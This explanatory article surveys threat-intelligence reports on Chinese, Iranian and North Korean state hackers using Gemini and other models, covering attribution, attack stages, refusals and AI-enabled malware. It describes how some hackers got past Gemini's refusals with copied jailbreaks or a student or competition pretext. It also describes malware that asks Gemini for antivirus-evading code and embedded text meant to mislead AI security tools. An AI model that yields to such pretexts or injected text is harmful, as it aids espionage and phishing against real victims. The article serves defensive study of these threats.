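# How Chinese, Iranian and Russian State Hackers Used Google's Gemini

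## State hacking groups, the stages of an attack, and how Google sees their prompts

The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the Google unit that tracks hackers, published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* on 12 February 2026. The report describes how government hackers used Gemini, Google's AI model, from October to December 2025. GTIG found that teams from China, Iran and North Korea worked faster by using Gemini to research the people and organisations they meant to attack, to write and translate deceptive messages, and to write and repair code. It had not seen any of them gain "breakthrough capabilities", though it could judge only the activity it was able to see. The report also covers companies and researchers who tried to copy Gemini by questioning it at great length, and criminals' use of AI.

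### Groups and their labels

A state-backed group is a hacking team that analysts judge to be working for or alongside a government. Security researchers also call such a team an advanced persistent threat, or APT. These groups mostly spy, but they sometimes carry out sabotage.

Analysts seldom learn the names of the people involved in an attack. They start with technical traces, such as the internet address an intruder connected from, the web domain behind a fake login page, or a piece of malicious software. *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023), written for Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, describes how analysts work from there. They first link related traces, such as those from two break-ins that used the same server. From the linked traces they build a profile of how skilled and well organised the attackers are and what they seem to want.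 They identify who is responsible last, if at all, and may identify only the sponsor who ultimately benefits.

That last step can be quite indirect. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2023* concluded that the Iranian group APT42 "likely" works for the intelligence organisation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, based on the group's choice of targets. APT42 goes after dissidents, journalists, think tanks and former Iranian officials, whom that organisation is responsible for watching. This argument from motive is fairly good when the targets are so particular, but it leaves room for error, so Google grades its own attributions by confidence. In Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution*, a page of product documentation, "confirmed" means full confidence that some activity belongs to a group, "suspected" means moderate or high confidence, and "possible association" means low confidence,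 perhaps based on a single overlap.

Analysts can be confident in an attribution that is not precise. Collier and Ronis point out that an analyst may be sure a Russian state sponsor was behind an operation but much less sure which Russian team carried it out. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has written that people in the field traditionally considered attribution "more art than science". It now scores each piece of evidence for reliability and credibility to make its results depend less on a few researchers' instincts.

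GTIG's labels show how far its analysts have got in identifying a group. When Mandiant's analysts can't yet tie activity to a known group, they open an "uncategorized" cluster and label it UNC followed by a number. They usually build the cluster around one fact from one incident, such as a malicious program that connects to a domain the attackers control. If they gather enough evidence, they give the cluster an APT number, or a FIN number if the hackers are after money. This can take a long time. APT42 has been active since at least 2015, and Mandiant tracked it as UNC788 until August 2022.

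TEMP is a third, provisional label, and accounts of it differ. In 2023, Mandiant described UNC as the newer name for TEMP. According to *What's in a Name?*, a guide from the organisers of the security trade fair Infosecurity Europe, TEMP marks a coherent group whose motives analysts cannot yet state with high confidence.

GTIG can attribute a group to a country even when the group has a UNC label. In the February report, it called UNC2970 a "North Korean government-backed actor" without qualification. Its wording was slightly weaker for the four Chinese groups. It discussed them among state-sponsored hackers but called them all "PRC-based", which is a claim about where they are. For APT41, it also wrote only that the activity was "likely associated" with the group.

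The table lists every group in the report's hacking cases. None of them is Russian, although the report mentions Russia when it discusses propaganda.

| Group | Country | What it used Gemini for, October to December 2025 | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temp.HEX | China | Compiling details on individuals, including people in Pakistan, and on separatist organisations | Basin Castle, Mustang Panda, Twill Typhoon, Earth Preta |
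| APT31 | China | Analysing software flaws and planning tests against US targets | Tide Castle, Violet Typhoon, Zirconium, Judgment Panda |
| UNC795 | China | Fixing code and doing research, several days a week; work on an AI tool for auditing code | |
| APT41 (likely) | China | Fixing and translating code; learning to use open-source tools | Spire Castle |
| APT42 | Iran | Finding official email addresses, inventing cover stories, translating; developing malicious tools | Calanque Ion |
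| UNC2970 | North Korea | Profiling defence and cybersecurity companies, down to job roles and salaries | Probably Temp.Hermit, now Hermit Neptune |
| UNC6418 | Unattributed | Looking for account credentials and email addresses | |

The last column is long because every security company has its own names for the groups. For instance, the names for Temp.HEX and APT31 that end in Panda and Typhoon come from other companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* gives them as equivalents, but they match only roughly. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and their techniques, warns that organisations' definitions of a group may overlap only in part and may conflict over specific activity. Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador (2025), in *Hesperus is Phosphorus*, found that the inconsistency is a serious obstacle for anyone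 trying to combine reports from several companies. The link between UNC2970 and Temp.Hermit is also a judgement, which Mandiant holds with high confidence.

On 24 July 2026, GTIG began replacing its APT and TEMP labels with two-word names, as it explained in *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026). The second word gives the country or type: Castle for China, Ion for Iran, Neptune for North Korea and Relic for Russia. GTIG still uses UNC labels for clusters at an early stage. It cautioned that exact comparisons between companies' groups would still rarely be possible, because no two organisations see the same activity.

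### The stages of an attack

Security analysts divide an intrusion into stages, which together are called the attack lifecycle. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, the January 2025 report that began the series, lists seven. To see how they fit together, suppose that a small institute advises its government on fishing rights, and a neighbouring state wants to read the institute's drafts before the two countries negotiate.

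In the first stage, reconnaissance, the hackers find out who works at the institute, who is writing the drafts and which conferences that person attends. A chatbot can summarise staff biographies and work out who reports to whom, even from web pages in a language the hackers cannot read. In the next stage, weaponisation, the hackers prepare the means of attack, here a conference programme with malicious code hidden in the file. A chatbot can write or fix parts of the code. The third stage is delivery, usually by phishing, which means sending a message that tricks someone into opening a file or giving up a password. Here the hackers write to the analyst posing as the conference's organisers. Clumsy grammar used to expose such messages, but a chatbot can write the invitation in the right language and tone, and keep answering the analyst's questions for two weeks.

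In the exploitation stage, the analyst opens the file, and a flaw in an out-of-date word processor lets the hidden program run. The hackers had to know about the flaw, and a chatbot can explain it to them if it is already public. During installation, the program sets itself to start again whenever the computer does. In the next stage, called command and control, or C2, it contacts a server that the hackers rent and waits for instructions. At both of these stages, a chatbot can answer questions that an institute's own IT staff might ask, such as how a computer starts its programs or why a connection keeps failing.

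In the seventh stage, called "actions on objectives", the hackers do what they broke in to do. They look through the institute's files, copy the drafts and perhaps move on to a colleague's computer. A chatbot can help them sort and transfer files in bulk, or translate what they have stolen. Some of the hackers in GTIG's first report had asked Gemini about saving emails out of Gmail and uploading large files to OneDrive. GTIG calls what intruders do once they are in "post-compromise activity", which includes hiding and gaining wider privileges on the network.

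Not every attack goes through every stage. APT42, for example, mostly steals passwords, so it often doesn't need a malicious file. In the spring of 2021, according to Mandiant, the group posed as a well-known journalist who wanted an interview, and corresponded with its first target for 37 days before sending a link to a fake login page. The hackers did this without a chatbot, but a chatbot might let one hacker keep up more of these correspondences at once. Help with one stage doesn't guarantee success at the others. Even a persuasive invitation with a malicious document attached will fail if the document relies on a flaw that the target has fixed by updating its word processor.

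### From a server to a prompt

In the January 2025 report, which covered the Gemini web application, GTIG explained how it finds these users. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* cites a Google spokesperson as saying that the research ran over the course of 2024.

GTIG identifies the hackers' accounts before it reads their prompts. It tracks known groups and their infrastructure, such as the servers they operate from, by what it described only as "a wide variety of technical signals", then looks for the same signals on Google's own services. In the invented case, GTIG might already know the server that sent the false conference invitation. If someone signs in to a Google account from that server and opens Gemini, the account very likely belongs to the hackers. GTIG's analysts then read the account's prompts with help from language models.

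GTIG has to work in this order because many of the prompts look ordinary. UNC2970 asked about job roles and salaries at defence companies, as any recruiter might, and GTIG said this blurred the line between professional research and reconnaissance. Requests for code can look ordinary too. Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told TechTarget that hackers were readily using models to write code that is "not inherently malicious" but still streamlines their operations. The significance of a request therefore often depends on who made it, so GTIG's description of what a group did with Gemini can be only as reliable as its match between the user account and the group. If GTIG wrongly matched a legitimate security tester's account to a group, it would record the tester's questions as espionage. Outsiders cannot repeat the match because Google holds the account records.

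When Google matches Gemini activity to the right group, its evidence is unusually direct because it has both the prompts and the replies. It can tell that UNC795 used Gemini several days a week, and that Gemini refused to build some of what the group asked for. Investigators who have only the finished tool must infer how it was made. GTIG examined COINBAIT, a criminal kit for stealing cryptocurrency users' passwords, and inferred from traces such as oddly wordy log messages that its makers had used an AI coding tool.

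It is much harder to establish what the hackers did with Gemini's replies. GTIG wrote in February that its understanding had improved during the quarter because it had seen "direct and indirect links" between the use of Gemini and real attacks. The clearest link involved UNC6418, which used Gemini to search for certain email accounts and shortly afterwards sent phishing messages to all of them. In other cases, GTIG could see only the exchanges with Gemini. For instance, it saw propagandists asking for help with articles but had not found the resulting text in circulation.

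The January 2025 study covered accounts that GTIG had linked to known groups, so it would have missed any group that GTIG had never identified or that kept its Gemini account well apart from its attack servers. GTIG wrote in February that the hackers' own "operational security failures" had allowed it to act more broadly against some campaigns. The sample therefore seems likely to over-represent careless hackers.

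Google also does not have its competitors' prompt records. GTIG reported that Temp.HEX used "Gemini and other AI tools" and that APT42 used "generative AI models, including Gemini", but it did not name the others. A group can also download a published model and run it on its own machines, in which case no company has a log of the prompts.

The known cases set a minimum for how much the groups used AI, but the full extent is unknown. The most ambitious work may well be missing, since a team with a new technique has good reason to keep it off a service whose owner reads the prompts. But privately run models have to be good enough to justify the effort. GTIG found in February that criminals who wanted their own models struggled to build them and fell back on mature commercial ones, including Gemini. State teams have more money and patience, and we can't tell from Google's logs whether they face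 the same difficulty.

GTIG has broadened its coverage since the first report. In November 2025 it wrote that its findings rested on "the broader threat landscape", and in February it also analysed malicious programs that send their own requests to Gemini while they run. For the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 it drew on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins as well as on Gemini, and the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of November 2026 extends to "other non-Google tools". The later reports are therefore better evidence about hacking in general, but they are harder to compare with the earlier ones because some of the apparent growth between reports may come from GTIG looking in more places.

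## 2024: productivity gains without new capabilities

On 14 February 2024, almost a year before GTIG's first report on state hackers' use of AI, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that five state-backed hacking groups had been using OpenAI's models. Microsoft had noticed activity from infrastructure that it already linked to known groups. It passed the details to OpenAI, which closed the accounts. GTIG later started from known groups too, so the two investigations could both have missed groups that were not yet known.

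The table combines accounts from Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024).

| Microsoft's name | Country | Other names | What it used OpenAI's models for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia | APT28, Fancy Bear | Reading up on satellite communications and radar imaging; basic scripts |
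| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Kimsuky, Velvet Chollima | Finding experts on North Korea; drafting messages, probably for phishing; understanding published software flaws |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten | Writing phishing emails; help with code; ways to avoid detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Aquatic Panda, RedHotel | Researching companies and security tools; scripts; translation; commands for use after a break-in |
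| Salmon Typhoon | China | APT4, Maverick Panda | Looking up intelligence agencies and prominent people; translating technical papers; fixing code |

Much of this is what a student or an office worker might use a chatbot for. Microsoft likened Salmon Typhoon's questions to search engine queries. A few requests were plainly hostile. Crimson Sandstorm used a model to write a fake email from an international development agency, and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the hackers had built. Microsoft mentioned only one refusal, when Salmon Typhoon asked for code that looked malicious.

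Microsoft concluded that the hackers were treating AI as "another productivity tool". Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had seen a particularly new technique, or a significant attack that used the models they were monitoring. OpenAI had earlier tested GPT-4, then its leading model, with outside security experts and found that the model offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond those of existing non-AI tools.

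The tests and the hackers' behaviour supported the same conclusion, which makes it more believable. But five groups is a small sample, and the companies did not publish how many accounts or prompts they had examined. Microsoft also described what it saw as "early-stage" moves, which don't reveal much about what the hackers would do once they knew the tools well.

### Who used Gemini

The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) had many more cases for *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, its January 2025 report on the use of Gemini during 2024. GTIG found state-backed groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini and gave figures for four of them: over 20 Chinese groups, over 10 Iranian, nine North Korean and three Russian. The Russian groups made little use of it. GTIG did not describe what the groups from the other countries did.

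Iranian groups used Gemini most, although China had about twice as many groups on the service. A good deal of Iran's use came from one group, APT42, which accounted for over 30% of the Iranian groups' total, roughly three times an equal share. Iranian operators also accounted for three quarters of Gemini use by people running information operations, which are coordinated and deceptive attempts to influence public opinion.

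These shares are hard to interpret because GTIG did not publish the totals behind them. A large share doesn't necessarily mean success, either. One North Korean group repeatedly asked for code to record from a webcam, which GTIG thought might show frustration with Gemini's answers. If GTIG was counting prompts, each retry after a disappointing answer would have raised the group's total.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, draws on over 12,000 real instances of AI involvement in cyber incidents, all from GTIG's catalogue. Those may well include more than state hackers' use of Gemini, but the few dozen examples in the January report are probably a small selection of what Google holds.

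### What the groups asked for

Iranian groups used Gemini heavily for reading and writing. GTIG found that APT42 researched individual policy and defence experts, then used Gemini to write and edit phishing material. Some of it had a cybersecurity theme and was tailored to a US defence organisation. The group also asked Gemini for translations into fluent English.

APT42 also researched software flaws that were already public. It asked Gemini for a list of critical vulnerabilities from 2023 and about particular products, including those of the router maker MikroTik and the workplace software company Atlassian. It's unclear how the group divided its effort, because GTIG wrote both that APT42's use of Gemini reflected its focus on phishing and that most of the group's efforts went into known vulnerabilities.

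The Iranian groups also asked about satellite jamming, drones, Israel's missile defences and how to jam F-35 fighter jets. They may have been choosing organisations to attack or doing research for a military sponsor. APT42 asked for help with training material on how offensive security teams could use AI, which GTIG took as a sign that the group was studying how to use AI in attacks.

In GTIG's description, the Chinese groups resembled an IT administrator trying to save time. One group asked how to sign a Microsoft Outlook plug-in so that it would look trustworthy to the computers receiving it, and then how to install it silently on all of them. It also asked how to find the network addresses that administrators were using. Another group asked for help with a file-sharing tool that was mishandling Chinese characters.

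The requests resemble an administrator's because an intruder in a company's network wants to do many of the same things, such as install software on many machines, read their logs and find out who has the most privileges. GTIG thought many of the Chinese requests were meant for use in networks the groups had already entered. It did not identify the networks, so it seems to have inferred this from the questions and who was asking them.

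The Iranian and Chinese groups differed in emphasis. Iranian groups also asked for help with code, and Chinese groups researched the US military and looked for the web domains of targets in eight countries, mostly government agencies. The differences may have little to do with AI. APT42 specialised in deceptive correspondence before it had a chatbot, so it makes sense that it would use one for the same purpose.

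North Korean groups did some of both, and also drafted cover letters and looked up average salaries. GTIG linked the job research to a scheme in which thousands of North Koreans take IT jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send their wages to the regime. One group asked about companies and organisations across a range of industries and regions, including some that it also tried to attack in campaigns that Google detected and disrupted. GTIG did not say whether the questions came before the attacks or helped with them.

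### What Gemini refused

Gemini summarised, explained and translated text and wrote simple code for these users, but it generally refused elaborate or openly malicious requests. According to GTIG, Gemini refused to write a tool for knocking a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Hackers also failed to get its help with phishing Gmail users, stealing data from the Chrome browser or evading Google's checks on new accounts. A Chinese group failed to get its help taking apart Carbon Black, a security product that monitors computers for signs of intrusion.

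In a handful of cases, hackers tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. They copied these from public websites and added their own request at the end. Others reworded a refused request or sent it again. All of these attempts failed, but nobody in the sample had tried very hard. One group gave up on its session after a single refusal. By November 2025, GTIG had reported a hacker who was refused and then got an answer by inventing an innocent reason for asking.

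Gemini gave one group Python code for converting data from one format to another, but refused to write the same code in VBScript, a scripting language for Windows. GTIG did not explain the refusal. Malicious email attachments have often used VBScript, so the language may have triggered the safeguards more than what the code would do.

GTIG wrote that Gemini had not produced "malware or other content that could plausibly be used in a successful malicious campaign". This seems fair for the failed attempts to abuse Google's own products, which GTIG was discussing at that point, but it would be too strong as a description of everything in the report. For example, Gemini gave a North Korean group short pieces of code for detecting a virtual machine, a simulated computer in which analysts often run suspicious files. Malware that detects one can avoid doing anything harmful until the analyst has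 finished. Gemini also supplied several versions of the webcam code and gave APT42 its tailored text.

None of these necessarily looks malicious on its own. Alex Delamotte of SentinelOne told TechTarget that hackers who ask for such code are like the testers companies hire to attack their systems, who have always borrowed open-source code to save time.

It's also uncertain how much the refusals mattered. Writing for Google, Venables and Kiel (2025) said in *New AI, cybercrime reports underscore need for security best practices* that safeguards had prevented hackers from using its AI for "more disruptive purposes". OpenAI had instead stressed that its model wasn't capable of much more, and GTIG gave both explanations. If the models' lack of ability was holding hackers back, better models would remove the obstacle, but if it was refusals, hackers would need a way around the safeguards or a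 model without any. The 2024 record can't settle this because the hackers seldom asked for anything ambitious enough to test either explanation.

### AI as another toolkit

GTIG compared generative AI's usefulness to skilled hackers with that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike. Metasploit is a collection of ready-made attack programs, and Cobalt Strike is a commercial product for controlling computers after a break-in. Both are meant for security testers who have permission to attack a network, but hackers use them too. They save a skilled person from building everything from scratch. GTIG thought AI could also help less skilled hackers by teaching them and letting them adopt existing techniques sooner.

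Toolkits like these can do a great deal of harm without containing anything new, because they make known techniques available to more people, so the comparison is less comforting than it may sound. It is also imperfect, because Metasploit contains attacks that someone has already built and tested, while Gemini mostly gave explanations and short pieces of code that the hackers still had to put to use. But Gemini can also translate an email into Hebrew or explain an error message, which Metasploit can't do.

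GTIG concluded overall that AI let hackers "move faster and at higher volume", but that they were not developing novel capabilities. The second claim has better support. GTIG had the prompts, and it told TechTarget that they concerned techniques and vulnerabilities that other people had already published. It is reasonable to guess from the kind of help the hackers received that AI saved them time, but GTIG did not publish any measurement of how much, such as how long a group took to prepare a phishing campaign with and without Gemini.

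Saving time on one task doesn't always speed up an attack either. If a group can write a convincing email in ten minutes but needs a month to find a way past the target's defences, writing the email faster hardly matters. For the Google DeepMind paper, researchers looked for these bottlenecks by sorting GTIG's cases into seven typical attack sequences, then asking at which stages AI could make the most difference.

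DRAGONBRIDGE, a pro-China group that runs information operations, had been using AI-generated news presenters in its YouTube videos since 2022, but GTIG found that they did not significantly increase engagement from real viewers. This is one of the few cases in the report where GTIG could compare a group's use of AI with the results.

GTIG used "novel" to mean a technique that nobody had used before. A team that learns a well-known technique from a chatbot has not invented anything, but it can now attack in a way it couldn't before. GTIG's remark about less skilled hackers allows for this. The report therefore gives good evidence that AI had not produced new kinds of attack in 2024, but weaker evidence that no group had become more capable.

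Google had an interest in the finding. On the day GTIG published, the company's president of global affairs wrote that defenders were "still ahead -- for now" and called for government policies to help American AI companies keep their lead. Microsoft and OpenAI also sell AI and had similar reasons to play down the danger. But Check Point, a security company that might gain from alarm, agreed with Google. Its threat intelligence manager, Sergey Shykevich, told TechTarget that hackers were mainly using AI to streamline daily work, and that his company had not seen them use it to create sophisticated or novel malware.

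In January 2025, GTIG warned that hackers would change their methods as new models and AI agents appeared. In April, Sandra Joyce, who leads Google Threat Intelligence, still thought that much of the discussion was "overly alarmist". Joyce (2025) wrote in *Data-driven insights into AI and cybersecurity* that hackers were making existing stages of an attack more efficient but had not developed fundamentally new attacks. By November she was describing "a new phase". Joyce (2025) reported in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* that hackers had begun to deploy malware that queried a language model while it ran. In May 2026, GTIG described a move towards the "industrial-scale application" of generative models by attackers.

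## 2025: custom tools, unfamiliar systems and exposed secrets

GTIG published its second report on hackers' use of AI, *Advances in Threat Actor Usage of AI Tools*, on 5 November 2025. Many of the requests it described were like those in the 2024 study, such as requests to translate messages, explain software flaws and fix code. But some groups now wanted help working inside unfamiliar kinds of system, and others were building their own tools. GTIG usually described what a group asked for, and wrote less about Gemini's answers and very little about whether they worked in an attack.

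### Help with unfamiliar systems and code

One group, which GTIG suspected was Chinese, used Gemini at almost every stage of an intrusion. It researched targets and phishing methods, then asked for help with moving between machines, running its control servers and copying data out. Some of this work was on Windows, but the group also needed help with cloud services and with two products that GTIG thought were unfamiliar to the group, vSphere and Kubernetes. Companies use vSphere to run many virtual machines on their own servers, and Kubernetes to manage containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, across many computers.

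An intruder who knows only Windows can easily struggle in such a network, because they need different commands even to find out what is running and where. The group used Gemini to help identify Kubernetes systems and to generate commands to list their contents.

It also held access tokens for virtual servers rented from Amazon. Whoever holds such a token can act as the legitimate user until it expires, often within hours. The group asked Gemini how to use the tokens, and GTIG thought the group probably wanted to get further into a victim's systems or steal data. A fast answer helps because a token may expire while a hacker is still reading Amazon's manuals. GTIG did not report whether the group succeeded.

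GTIG counted all this as productivity rather than a novel capability. That's fair in that any competent cloud administrator knows the answers. But if the group could not have found its way around these systems alone, it gained more than speed. GTIG did not explain how it knew that the systems were unfamiliar to the group. It may have judged from the questions, which would be weak evidence because experts look things up too.

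Another group with links to China focused on email. It used Gemini to write phishing material and to develop a program that scanned government web domains for email servers with known flaws. It also worked on tools for stealing messages from servers it had broken into. The group's questions about login details suggested to GTIG that it had access to several organisations.

Some hackers, including this group, posed as students or as players in a hacking competition and got help that Gemini had first refused. The 2024 record had left it unclear whether refusals or the model's limited ability were holding hackers back. For this group it was the refusal, because Gemini gave a useful answer once the group changed its story. Joyce wrote that the group kept up the pretence for several weeks. Google eventually disabled its accounts, but iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google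 says* pointed out that acting after detection gives hackers time to benefit before they lose access.

Google also adjusted Gemini, and the separate classifiers that screen requests, to refuse such help. GTIG acknowledged that the same prompts would be harmless from a genuine competitor, which limits how strict the refusals can be.

Throughout August 2025, APT41 asked Gemini for help with C++ and Go code for several tools, including a command-and-control framework that it called OSSTUN. It also asked about two public code libraries for obfuscation, which disguises a program so that analysts and security software have trouble working out what it does. The group was evidently writing OSSTUN itself and using Gemini for technical support. GTIG did not say whether APT41 finished the framework or used it on anyone.

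The report covers two North Korean groups with different aims. One of them, UNC1069, steals cryptocurrency. It asked Gemini where wallet programs keep their data and had it write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings, which let the group keep up a conversation with a target whose language its members may not speak. The group also tried to get code for stealing cryptocurrency and fake update instructions for collecting passwords. GTIG described these only as attempts, so it's unclear how much Gemini provided.

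UNC4899 used Gemini to develop code, improve its tools and research ways to exploit software flaws. GTIG inferred that the group was probably preparing to attack web browsers and edge devices, such as the routers and firewalls that connect an organisation to the internet.

### How TEMP.Zagros exposed its own server

TEMP.Zagros, better known as MuddyWater, is an Iranian group that Unit 42 attributes to the Ministry of Intelligence and Security. In its noisy early campaigns, it sent phishing emails in large numbers and controlled the computers it reached with ordinary remote-support software, the kind IT helpdesks use. GTIG found that the group had moved from public tools to custom malware, including a control server written in Python and web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder operate a hacked web server remotely. Custom tools take more work, but security products are less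 likely to recognise them.

The group used Gemini for research to support this work. GTIG called the result "an evolution in the group's capability", a description it did not apply to the other state groups.

The hackers asked Gemini for help with a script that waited for encrypted requests, decrypted them and carried out the commands inside, such as transferring a file. The code contained the control server's address and the encryption key, so the hackers gave both to Google when they shared the script.

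This was a serious mistake because defenders who know a control server's domain can block it and look for computers that have contacted it, which are probably infected. If they also have the key, they may be able to read intercepted instructions. GTIG wrote that the information helped it disrupt the wider campaign, but did not say how many victims it found or how long the disruption lasted.

The mistake is understandable, because programmers usually paste in the whole of a faulty script when the fault could be anywhere. Hackers who write their own tools have more secrets to expose this way than those who ask general questions or use public software. They could avoid the risk by removing the secrets first or by running a model on their own machines.

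The security company Group-IB described another MuddyWater campaign, first seen on 26 January 2026, which used several new malicious programs against organisations and individuals, mainly in the Middle East and North Africa. The hackers controlled one of these programs, a backdoor called CHAR, through the messaging service Telegram. Group-IB found emojis in four of CHAR's internal status messages. Human malware authors rarely use emojis there and AI models often do, so Group-IB concluded that a model had probably written parts of the code. Unit 42 drew the same conclusion from the emojis in what appears to be the same program, so the two findings amount to one piece of evidence.

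Group-IB connected this to Google's finding, and summarised that finding as MuddyWater using Gemini to write malware. GTIG had said only that the group used Gemini for research to support malware development. It isn't possible to tell from the emojis which model the hackers used, and Google had already disabled the accounts it knew about.

It's also hard to say how much of MuddyWater's improvement came from AI. Unit 42 thought the group was probably receiving considerably more resources and coordinating with other Iranian units, and either could explain its better tools. The group was still careless. Group-IB found a publicly accessible directory of hacking tools on one of MuddyWater's servers and obtained the source code that ran the server.

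### APT42's search tool for personal data

APT42, the Iranian group that had used Gemini heavily in 2024, kept using it to write phishing messages, often posing as people at well-known think tanks. It also tried to build what GTIG called a "Data Processing Agent", a tool to turn plain-language questions into database queries.

Suppose an intelligence officer wants to know who called a journalist in March and then flew to Vienna within a week. The call records are in one table of a database, the phone owners' names in a second and the flights in a third. To match records across the three tables, someone has to write a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. With a tool like APT42's, the officer types the question and the model writes the SQL.

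To do this, the model needs the database's schema, which lists the tables and what each column contains. APT42 gave Gemini schemas for several kinds of personal data. According to GTIG, the queries were meant to link a phone number to its owner, track a person's travel patterns and list people who had something in common. A schema needn't contain records, so Google may have learned what kinds of information APT42 had, or hoped to get, without learning whose it was.

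None of these searches is new, and a trained analyst could do all of them. But making them easier could be worse for a dissident than a new hacking technique. An agency that steals data in bulk may have far more of it than its analysts have time to search. If any officer can query the database, the agency can look into many more people, including those who were never important enough to justify an analyst's time.

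The tool could also be dangerous when it fails. A model may write a query that runs but answers a slightly different question, for example by matching two people who share a name. An officer who can't read SQL couldn't easily notice the mistake, and the wrong person would end up on the list.

APT42 already spied on dissidents and journalists, so it would plausibly want such a tool. Iran International's *Charming Kitten exposed* reports, based on leaked documents, that a cyber unit of the Revolutionary Guards built a database with a similar purpose, called Kashef, or "Revealer". It connects people through their phone calls, flights and locations, and alerts agents when two phone numbers of interest turn up in the same place. It covers journalists, dual nationals and embassy staff, among others. The unit got some of the information by hacking airlines and police forces. Nariman Gharib, a cybersecurity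 analyst, told the outlet that the system was meant to support assassinations, but the outlet noted that in many cases the unit did not appear to intend physical harm.

GTIG did not connect APT42's tool to Kashef, and the third version of Kashef was already running in June 2022, before chatbots like Gemini existed. It is also unclear whether the same people were involved. The security company DomainTools considers Charming Kitten, the unit in the leak, to be APT42, while MITRE ATT&CK's *APT42* lists the two separately because they appear to be distinct despite some overlap. Still, Kashef suggests that Iranian intelligence has the data and the motive for a tool like APT42's.

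GTIG disabled the accounts and described the tool as an attempt, without saying how well it worked. Despite its name, the tool GTIG described did one fairly narrow job and was not an AI agent that plans and carries out a series of steps.

### Productivity gains or new malware?

GTIG wrote in the report's summary that hackers were "no longer leveraging artificial intelligence (AI) just for productivity gains" and were deploying new AI-enabled malware in active operations. But it ended four case studies, on the suspected Chinese group in cloud systems, UNC1069, APT42 and the propagandists, by likening them to its January finding that hackers had used Gemini for productivity rather than novel capabilities. A reader could conclude from the report either that hackers' use of AI had changed fundamentally or that it had hardly changed.

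GTIG based the case studies on conversations that known groups held with Gemini, but based the claim in the summary on malicious programs that use a language model while they run, such as PROMPTFLUX.

GTIG found PROMPTFLUX by searching for code rather than by tracking a known group. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), GTIG researchers were searching VirusTotal for any code that contacted Gemini. VirusTotal is a Google-owned service where people upload files to see whether antivirus products flag them. PROMPTFLUX's developer kept uploading new versions there, probably to check whether they would escape detection.

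PROMPTFLUX displays a fake installer to distract the user while it works in the background. It contains a key for Gemini's API, which lets other software use the model. It periodically requests code from Gemini that would help it get past antivirus software. One version requests a complete rewrite of itself every hour. Some antivirus products detect malware by comparing files with patterns from known examples, and a program that keeps changing its code might no longer match.

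But PROMPTFLUX was unfinished. In the version GTIG described in most detail, its developer had switched off the part that would replace the old code with the new, so the program only saved Gemini's replies in a log. GTIG judged that the program could not compromise a victim's device or network. GTIG didn't know who had made it, but the file names resembled those that profit-seeking criminals use, and there was no evidence that a government was involved.

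Outside specialists were unimpressed by PROMPTFLUX, which had no method of its own for evading antivirus software and relied on Gemini to supply one. *AI Autopsy* (O'Flaherty, 2025) quoted the security consultant Tony Gee, who drew on an argument by the malware researcher Marcus Hutchins and said Gemini could not do this. David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro added that contact with Gemini could itself give the malware away on a network where nobody uses Gemini. Google had also disabled the program's keys, which made new infections ineffective. *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026), written for the security company Expel, reported a later interview in which Hutchins said that self-rewriting malware had existed for decades and that modern security products therefore watch what a program does instead of how its code looks.

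Gee's objection, unlike those from Sancho and Hutchins, depends on how capable Gemini was in 2025. It may no longer apply if the model improves, because PROMPTFLUX's author set the malware to use the latest stable release.

PROMPTFLUX was one of five programs that GTIG listed as malware with novel AI capabilities:

| Program | Role of AI | Who made or used it | GTIG's description |
|---|---|---|---|
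| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini supplies code meant to evade antivirus software | Unknown | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | A model writes scripts for finding, stealing and encrypting files | Researchers at New York University | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | A model writes commands for collecting documents | APT28, a Russian state group | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools already on the victim's computer search it for secrets | Not named | Observed in operations |
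| FRUITSHELL | Text in the program is meant to mislead AI-based security tools | Not named | Observed in operations |

PROMPTLOCK was an academic prototype that the security company ESET at first mistook for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. FRUITSHELL, as GTIG describes it, does not use a model. GTIG had seen three of the listed programs in real operations, so "deploying" was accurate for those. It tied only PROMPTSTEAL to a government, and that program used a model other than Gemini.

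Google's other statements on the same day were milder. Joyce wrote that hackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware, and Google (2025) also described this as experimenting in a short announcement. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told O'Flaherty that most of it was experimental but "a step forward from hypothetical". This wording fits the evidence better than the summary's. The five programs show that a few people had started to build AI into malware, but in the conversations with Gemini, most of the state groups GTIG could watch were still using it as an assistant.

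The two kinds of evidence also involve different meanings of "novel". PROMPTSTEAL was built in a new way, because it got its commands from a model, but it used them to gather documents, as spies' malware has long done. MuddyWater's web shells were an ordinary kind of tool but an advance for that group.

Later figures suggest that malware involving AI was still rare among victims when GTIG found PROMPTFLUX. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 samples with some connection to AI, including programs that merely had "ChatGPT" in their file names. Only 12 had turned up on the customer computers that the company monitors, and none of those belonged to the five families on GTIG's list. But the monitoring data ended in June 2025 and came from one company's customers, so it could easily have missed a spying campaign against a few dozen offices in Ukraine.

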